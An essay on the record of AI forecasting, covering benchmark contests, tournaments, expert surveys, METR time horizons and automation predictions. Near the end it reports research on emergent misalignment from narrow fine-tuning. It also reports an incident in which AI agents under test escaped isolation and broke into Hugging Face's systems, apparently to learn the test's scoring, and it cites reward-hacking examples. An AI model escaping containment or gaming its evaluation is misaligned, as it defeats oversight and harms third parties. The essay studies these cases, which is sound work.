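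Clarke's two errors are both denials that something is possible, so they fit tournament forecasts only by analogy, because hardly anyone in a tournament answers 0%. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance nearly denies it, but one in fifty such events should still happen if the forecasts are well calibrated. One surprise is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's judgment, much weaker than several independent surprises in the same direction.

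### Steinhardt's contest on MATH

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems, by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The hardest benchmark for AI systems at the time was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had assembled. The best score on it was 6.9%, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

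The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected even that much. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' predictions. AI systems improved somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark but more slowly than expected at recognising pictures altered to fool them, so the forecasters were not too pessimistic about everything.

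The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, and one of them, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result without that limit. He didn't think removing it would have been enough for his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and they worked without the limit. But they thought there was only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would pass 50.3% even by 2026. The forecasters were also unlucky that the winning result came out on the day the forecasts were due.

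Clarke's advice to follow known trends would not have helped much here. MATH was new, so there were hardly any scores to extrapolate from, and the paper that introduced it said that simply enlarging models would be impractical if the trends of the time continued. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on scientific text. Minerva wrote out its working before answering, and Google's researchers took the most common of many answers, which added about 17 points to the 33.6% Minerva scored with one answer per problem. Researchers published the main evidence for both techniques in early 2022, months after the contest closed to new entries. The forecasters' mistake was therefore closer to a failure of imagination than to a failure of nerve.

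The forecasters could also have looked at how scores rose on other new benchmarks. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% in its first paper to 49% within a year. Such histories would have given them a reason to allow for a jump on MATH without knowing what would cause it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.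 By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows four of the answered questions about AI.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
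| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). On each question, the experts gave the outcome only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). They aren't independent, because faster progress in language models could account for most of them.

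The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and only a small share of them win gold. In 2022 no AI system was close. The systems that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 were reasoning models, the first of which came out two years after the forecasting tournament. The forecasters who gave this a 2.3% chance did not know about a method that came later, as in Steinhardt's contest.

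The forecasters had less excuse for their errors on MATH and MMLU. They could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, four months after the best MATH score reached 50%, up from about 7% a year earlier. Anyone who knew this had good reason to expect more surprises, yet most superforecasters gave the eventual score less than a 10% chance. They may have treated the jump as a one-off. Expecting a known trend to stop, without saying why, comes close to what Clarke meant by a failure of nerve.

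The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology, so the results don't show that experts have better judgement. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

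Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, this is the best evidence in Clarke's favour, because following the trend worked at least as well as the judgement of a highly selected group.

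Participants who were accurate on the short-term questions did not differ consistently from the others in their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so readers can't yet use the short-term scores to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### The standing panel and the 2025 benchmark survey

The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median forecast shows neither, so it should not be read as a consensus.

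Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

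The hard set contained only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on that post. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. When the question was asked, the four best models had each solved one, though not the same one. GPT-5.2's success rate on many similar problems could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also asked for the best score by any model, so one lucky run would decide the answer. Forecasters who estimated a typical model's ability would answer too low even if their estimate was right.

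Still, this looks like reluctance to extrapolate. Two months before the survey opened, the institute had reported that forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least 60% by 2030.

Forecasters can do well over a single year when they have recent results to start from. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares median forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes.

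| Benchmark | Best score beforehand | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55.0%, or 71.7% counting o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0%, or 24% counting o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters expected the FrontierMath score to rise twentyfold from its level before o3, and they were almost exactly right. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch AI attributes the large error on Cybench partly to forecasters who didn't extrapolate the trend.

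In February 2026 the institute reported that its median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test it runs to compare the two on the same kind of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this summary differed greatly from the full report. By July the institute judged that the systems had probably caught up, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The forecast could still turn out right, since it was about when AI would beat superforecasters, not match them.

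### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments mostly score questions about the next few years. The most widely quoted forecasts of transformative AI come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each researcher pairs a few years with probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each researcher's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

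| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These dates appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) also gives 2059, while later publications give 2060. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* points out that the date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years in the following year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys.

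New information should push a good forecast later about as often as earlier, because a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should do so now. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers were slow to react. But if the moves were independent and equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The surveys also sampled different groups, with the first two drawing on authors from two conferences and the later ones on authors from six publication venues.

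The wording of the question matters more than any of these changes. In the 2024 survey, researchers who estimated when every occupation could be automated gave 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap was 69 years in 2023. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be close, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers don't know why they are so far apart. Someone who gives both answers can't be following the known facts to a single conclusion, and a critic could call the group bold or timid depending on which question he quoted.

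It is also unclear which researchers answer these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and tend to expect faster progress. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. None of the predicted dates can be scored yet, since the earliest is 2042.

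In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of laypeople, or from older predictions that had already failed.

The last two AI Impacts surveys gave forecasts 24 and 18 years ahead, both within the same window. That is a reason for suspicion, but the date in the older predictions moved later as the years passed, while the date in the surveys has moved much closer than the passage of time alone would explain.

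Experts may still have useful knowledge despite Armstrong and Sotala's result. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public did far worse than the experts and superforecasters. The gap was about as large as the one between the median participant and the third percentile. People can learn from their mistakes on short-term questions, but nobody has had that chance with human-level AI, so expertise may give little advantage there.

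### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and surpass people at everything. When the group compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with events, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. A later estimate was nearer 75%. In the scenario, AI systems become better than any human programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. At 75%, it would happen in about November 2027. Both dates assume that the shortfall stays the same, and there is some reason to doubt this because the scenario describes progress accelerating.

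This is over-optimism, though mild compared with Simon's and Minsky's. Lifland's 2021 forecast for MATH was far too low, so he has erred in both directions within four years.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part, has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The combined forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, and in late July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters.

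A forecast date can move later without the forecasters having made a mistake. Suppose they think, correctly, that an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year. Its median date is then about three years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still about three years away, so the date has moved a year later. The Metaculus question also requires somebody to run an unusual set of tests on one system, and forecasters may have grown more doubtful that anyone will run them. Whether the earlier date was over-optimistic depends on when, and how, the question resolves.

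### METR's time horizons and the test of Clarke's remedy

Clarke told forecasters to follow technical trends to their conclusion. The best-known trend to try this on is in the time horizons published by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the AI system on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and most systems finish such tasks much faster than people do.

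Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best systems had been doubling about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR now puts at 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. The trend forecasts a horizon of 60 × 2^(346/207), or about 190 minutes, for a system released on that date. METR measured 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, just under 12 hours.

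| Doubling time | Source | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | – | 60 minutes |
| 207 days | Trend since 2019, published March 2025 | about 190 minutes |
| 131 days | Trend since 2023, fitted January 2026 | about 375 minutes |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, fitted January 2026 | about 890 minutes |
| – | Measured, Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes |

The forecast based on the seven-month trend was much better than the forecast of no growth, but it was still nearly four times too low. The no-growth forecast was 3.6 doublings too low, the seven-month forecast was 1.9 doublings too low, and the 89-day forecast was 0.3 doublings too high. The doubling time is in the exponent, as the speed was in Campbell's rocket calculation, so the choice of trend greatly affects the forecast.

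METR fitted the 89-day figure after most of the growth had already happened, so it is not a fair comparison. A fairer test starts from what a forecaster knew in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Seventy-three days of growth would raise that to about 565 minutes at the 89-day rate and about 410 at the 207-day rate. The faster trend was closer, but both were too low. Such measurements are uncertain enough that the gap between 565 and 719 may mean little. METR's range for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

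METR also changed its method between the two measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a move from 170 tasks to 228, with more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer, and a switch to different software for running them. Under the new method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 56 to 60 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a calculation error was corrected on 3 March 2026, which changed the figure METR had already published for Opus 4.6. People had timed themselves on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates.

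These changes are too small to make the seven-month forecast accurate. With the old method's starting point of 56 minutes, the forecast would have been even lower. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of METR's range for it, the seven-month trend would have given only about 340 minutes.

METR's researchers had already warned in the summary of their 2025 paper that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), the paper suggested a doubling every three to five months since then, though from only six data points. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every three months gives almost 14 hours and doubling every five months gives just under five, and the measured 12 hours lies between them. A forecaster in March 2025 therefore had to choose between a long trend with many data points and a short, more recent one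 that was much less certain, and Clarke's advice to follow the trend doesn't help with that choice.

If the horizon keeps growing at the new rate, researchers can't repeat the test for long with METR's present tasks, because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to more than 16 in about five weeks, by mid-March 2026.

### Refusals, wrong trends and new methods

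| Forecast | Outcome | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score for June 2022: 12.7% | 50.3% | Too pessimistic | New methods |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened | Too pessimistic | New methods |
| MATH and MMLU in the 2022 tournament: 9.3% and 7.2% chance (superforecasters) | Happened | Too pessimistic | Refusal to extrapolate |
| Cybench for 2025: 62% | 82% | Too pessimistic | Partly refusal to extrapolate |
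| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard for 2026: 14% | At least 33% | Too pessimistic | Refusal to extrapolate, on 15 problems |
| Time horizon for February 2026: 190 minutes | 719 minutes | Too pessimistic | Wrong trend |
| AI 2027's pace for 2025 | About 65–75% of it | Too optimistic | Wrong trend, too steep |
| Weakly general AI on Metaculus | Not yet | Unknown | Still open |

Among these forecasts, refusing to extrapolate comes closest to Clarke's failure of nerve, and failing to foresee a new method comes closest to his failure of imagination. Neither category covers a forecaster who extrapolates faithfully from the wrong trend. Clarke's test of whether the relevant facts were known does not clearly classify the seven-month forecast, because facts pointing to 12 hours and facts pointing to three hours were both in print in March 2025.

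The causes also overlap. METR's faster trend begins in 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which it had trained by trial and reward. If that new training method caused the acceleration, forecasters who trusted the older, better-documented trend made the same sort of mistake as Newcomb did with his law of scale. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up so much of the companies' spending on computing that they can no longer expand it as quickly. Extrapolating the doubling time alone would miss such a slowdown, because it ignores what is causing the growth.

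## AI developments that few forecasters had asked about

Forecasters in a survey or tournament answer only the questions that somebody thought to write. The Brier score is calculated from a probability and an outcome, so a development that nobody asked about doesn't affect it. If an organiser in 1985 had written forty questions about telephones, fax machines and cable television, a forecaster who answered them almost perfectly would have scored close to zero, the best possible score, even if neither of them had any idea that the World Wide Web was coming.

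Tournaments are bad at catching failures of imagination because their questions usually leave out what nobody has discovered yet. Questions about outcomes partly avoid this problem, since they can reveal a surprise about the method. The 2022 tournament did not ask about reasoning models, but forecasters' low odds on an Olympiad gold medal showed that they had not allowed for anything so effective. Brooks's prediction of an unnamed "next big thing" also left room for a surprise, but that openness made it hard to score.

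Any list of forecasting questions leaves out nearly everything, so it is easy to find gaps in hindsight. A fairer check is to compare a list written at the time with developments that clearly mattered, then see whether anyone had described the missing ones earlier.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

The first AI Impacts survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), asked machine learning researchers when they expected AI to reach each of 32 milestones. At least 24 researchers answered each question. Grace and colleagues wrote the questions after interviewing researchers, and the list closely follows what the field was working on in 2016. Eight of the 32 milestones concern games, including Go, StarCraft, poker, Angry Birds and Atari titles.

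| Milestone | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but no robot is publicly known to match a shop worker |
| Write simple Python routines, such as a sorting program | 8.2 | Language models could do this by about 2021 |
| Write a history essay that would get high grades at school | 9.6 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
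| Write a New York Times best-seller | 33 | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 | AI reached gold-medal standard at the school Olympiad, a different contest, in 2025 |

The researchers did answer questions about writing and robots, but they got the order wrong, expecting the laundry four years before the essay. A smaller survey from 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found the same order with a wider gap. One group of researchers gave a median of 5 years for the laundry and 25 for the essay. Only three people answered the laundry question and four the essay question, so the figures show little more than that some specialists still thought this way three years before ChatGPT.

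Missing questions are harder to notice than wrong answers like these, which anyone can score. None of the 32 milestones was to draw a picture from a written description, which programs did well by 2022. More importantly, Grace and colleagues treated the milestones as separate problems, each with its own date. By about 2023 a single language model could write the essay, the Python routine and a decent translation, though nobody had built it specifically for any of them. The survey had questions about machines that could do every task or just one, but none about a system that could do many.

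Grace and colleagues wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over longer periods has been impressively regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy. This is a reasonable defence of asking only about outcomes and not about discoveries, though it is weaker if a breakthrough changes the order in which the outcomes arrive.

### Writers, artists and cleaners

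In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk from computers. They ranked jobs rather than tasks. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to learn which features of a job, such as the need for finger dexterity or persuasion, went with each label. With this model, they estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

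| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Multimedia artists and animators | 1.5% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Developers of software applications | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 71% |
| Dishwashers | 77% |
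| Technical writers | 89% |

The ranking is hard to score strictly because it concerns whole jobs, and people still work in all of these. But generative AI has so far taken over far more of the work of illustrators and programmers than of cleaners. Frey and Osborne had labelled cleaning by hand as not automatable, which was a better judgement than the 69% probability of automation their model gave it.

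Frey and Osborne explained the low probabilities of automation they gave artists and writers by three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. They were right about the first. They expected robots to keep struggling with cluttered rooms and irregular objects for a decade or two. In their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* they expected automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports "long before the home or office", which is roughly what has happened.

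Frey and Osborne thought that a computer could produce something new fairly easily, and that the main obstacle to creativity was stating what people value in a poem or a painting clearly enough to write it into a program. Earlier in the same paper, they had discussed a 2004 forecast by two economists, Levy and Murnane, who wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows when turning left across traffic. Six years later, Google announced self-driving cars whose software had learned from data, without its engineers discovering those rules. Frey and Osborne understood this about driving, but they made the mistake of assuming that art would still require explicit rules. Image and text generators later learned from examples and from people's ratings of the results, without anyone having stated what makes a picture good.

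Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper already contained the general lesson, which suggests a failure of nerve. They even wrote that large collections of code might one day let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification, which is a fair description of what happened, yet their model put application developers among the safest workers. But nobody in 2013 had a method that could generate good text or pictures from data. The first paper on generative adversarial networks, an early method for making realistic images, came out the following year. By the knowledge test, they lacked a necessary method, and they had allowed for the possibility that one would appear. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had firmly believed creative work to be safe "in the absence of major leaps". That condition makes the forecast almost impossible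 to refute, because any development that contradicts it can be called a major leap.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had anticipated half of the surprise. In a 1988 passage quoted by Frey and Osborne, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level in intelligence tests or checkers, but that matching a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move about was hard and perhaps impossible. He expected robots to lag behind programs that reason, but he was not writing about essays and illustrations, which most people in 1988 would have thought harder than checkers. The researchers who predicted in 2016 that AI would manage laundry before essays therefore had a well-known argument, published 28 years earlier, that their date for laundry was too early, but much less reason to think their date for essays was too late.

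### Prompts, worked steps and reasoning

Three later surprises came from language models. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers showed that the model could pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, it supplied the French. It did this without the changes to its weights that ordinary training makes.

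The milestones of 2016 came close to covering the ability to learn a task from a few examples. One was to recognise a new kind of object after seeing a single labelled picture, with a median forecast of 9.4 years. The Python milestone allowed the system only a specification of the task and several examples, much like a prompt. So people had asked whether machines would learn from few examples, but not whether the ability would appear in a program trained only to predict text. Even that had precedents. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a small network that learned new mathematical functions from examples while its weights stayed fixed, and in 2019 GPT-2 would attempt a summary if a user typed "TL;DR" after an article. The new findings in 2020 were how many tasks this worked for and how much it improved with model size.

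The second surprise was how much better models did when they wrote out their steps. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model was already on sale, so anyone with an account could have tried this. Hobbyists had already written online in 2020 that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when it explained itself. Whether that counts as published depends on whether the coder includes message boards. A forecaster in Steinhardt's contest who had read those posts would have had reason to expect higher scores on MATH, but no measurement to base a number on.

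Reasoning models, the third case, are the least surprising because their ingredients were already in print, but many careful people still did not expect them. In 2023 Frey and Osborne suspected that language models might be close to their upper limit, since it wasn't clear that developers could find much more text or would spend much more on computing. These were sensible reasons to doubt the two known ways to improve a model. But Frey and Osborne did not consider that developers might train a model by rewarding it for right answers to problems that a computer can check. Yet in the same essay they remarked that AI does best where people know what to optimise for, as with the score in a video game, and a mathematics problem with a known answer also gives developers something to optimise for.

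Forecasters therefore had much of the information, but only as scattered observations that became important once somebody asked the right question about them. This resembles Stanford's problem of ideas that nobody has had. Clarke excused Comte because the vital fact had not yet been discovered. That excuse fits GPT-3 fairly well but fits the step-by-step prompt badly, since the fact there stayed undiscovered mostly because few people had looked for it.

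### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the clearest example in 2025. They fine-tuned finished models on one narrow task, writing computer code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow task makes a model's general behavior depart from what its developers intended.

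Other groups soon obtained the effect in different ways. Wang, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward instead of by example. They traced it to internal features that correspond to kinds of character. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models, one fine-tuned on narrow material about medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the finance model 34.5%.

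The size and cause of the effect are much less certain than those percentages suggest, partly because harmless training can produce some of it. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on aesthetic or scatological preferences, with no malicious content. Researchers asked each model eight of Betley's questions, 150 times each, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The aesthetic model gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%), and the scatological model gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%). Some studies that used openly malicious training data had found rates under 10%. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing a model's training in any direction, and a 6% rate after malicious training is very weak evidence that the malicious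 content caused the misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did induce the effect, but that small changes to the data made a large difference. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent cure turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

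A single misalignment rate also does not show how a model's behaviour has changed. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. Models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and a model with a low overall rate can still have changed a lot in one kind of behaviour. Only one person checked the study's automatic scoring, so its measurements need some caution too.

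None of the 32 milestones of 2016 resembles emergent misalignment, which isn't surprising, since the question makes sense only for a general-purpose model that people can retrain. To learn whether specialists would have foreseen it in 2024, somebody has to describe the training to them, withhold the result and collect their predictions. This is nearly useless after publication, especially once people have heard the explanation. If a model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, teaching it to deceive its users about code may well bring out a deceitful character in general, and people who hear this can easily feel that they would have guessed the result.

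By the knowledge test, a fact was missing, because nobody could know the result before somebody ran the experiment. But unlike Comte, who could not have bought a spectroscope, companies that sold fine-tuning could have checked at any time for side effects outside the subject of the training.

### Possibilities already on file

Many people know the phrase "failure of imagination" from the American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, not from Clarke. "Foresight—and Hindsight", a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, lists four kinds of failure: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The Commission's meaning was quite different from Clarke's, because the government already had much of the information it needed.

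In 1995 an accomplice in a plot against airliners told the Philippine police that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. That year a national intelligence estimate warned of attacks inside the United States and mentioned the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation. In 1998 the intelligence agencies received an unconfirmed report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hits the Pentagon, but dropped it partly because it seemed too unrealistic. The 9/11 Commission itself wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined".

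In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking possible but unlikely, because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. This reasoning was sound for hijackers who wanted to bargain, but the analysts assumed that all hijackers would, much as Newcomb assumed a single design of flying machine. Suicide bombers had already attacked American embassies with trucks.

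In Arthur C. Clarke's terms, the failure to anticipate the September 11 attacks looks more like a failure of nerve, with some reservations. The facts were secret and spread over several agencies, so hardly anyone could put them together. Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism at the White House, estimated that the warnings were buried among tens or hundreds of thousands of others. According to the 9/11 Commission, officials also misjudged the scale of the danger, which comes nearer to Arthur C. Clarke's second, looser sense of the phrase. Richard Clarke was sounding the alarm, and a week before the attacks he asked his superiors to picture the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans.

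The 9/11 Commission described a similar omission. As far as it could tell, no American polling organisation in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 thought terrorism worth a question in a major national survey. After Pearl Harbor, government specialists had developed methods for guarding against surprise attack. They would list the ways an enemy might attack, identify the signs of each, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. The Commission concluded that, for hijacked aircraft, these methods did not fail but "were not really tried".

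In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

Researchers had described the general possibility years earlier. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, try to break into other machines and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described systems that earn a high score without doing the job, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its own cameras. Neither paper forecast this incident or gave a date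 or probability. But they show that the vital facts were already known, so this was not a failure of imagination in Clarke's strict sense. It is better described as a failure to guard well enough against a known possibility, since OpenAI took precautions that did not hold.

In the 2016 survey that included the laundry question, Grace and colleagues had also asked researchers about the danger in general terms. They showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% said that working on the problem then was less valuable, or much less valuable, than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable.

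## Experiments on how forecasters can avoid each error

Forecasting records show which mistakes people made but not what would have prevented them. Researchers can help identify what works by giving a remedy to some forecasters at random and comparing their results with those of forecasters who didn't get it. Clarke advised following the known facts to their conclusion to avoid failures of nerve, and keeping an open mind about unknown facts to avoid failures of imagination. If the two failures need different remedies, each remedy should work best on its own kind of error.

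### Judging old forecasts after the outcome

Hindsight bias affects anyone who sorts old forecasts. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (a reprint of a 1975 paper), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) gave Israeli students 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, and three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending from the facts in the account.

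Fischhoff made 24 comparisons, using four events, between students who had read an outcome and students who had not. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. He then asked 80 other students to answer as if they had not read the ending, and they still gave it 9.2 points more than students who had not read it. When 94 more students guessed what uninformed students would say, the gap was 8.7 points.

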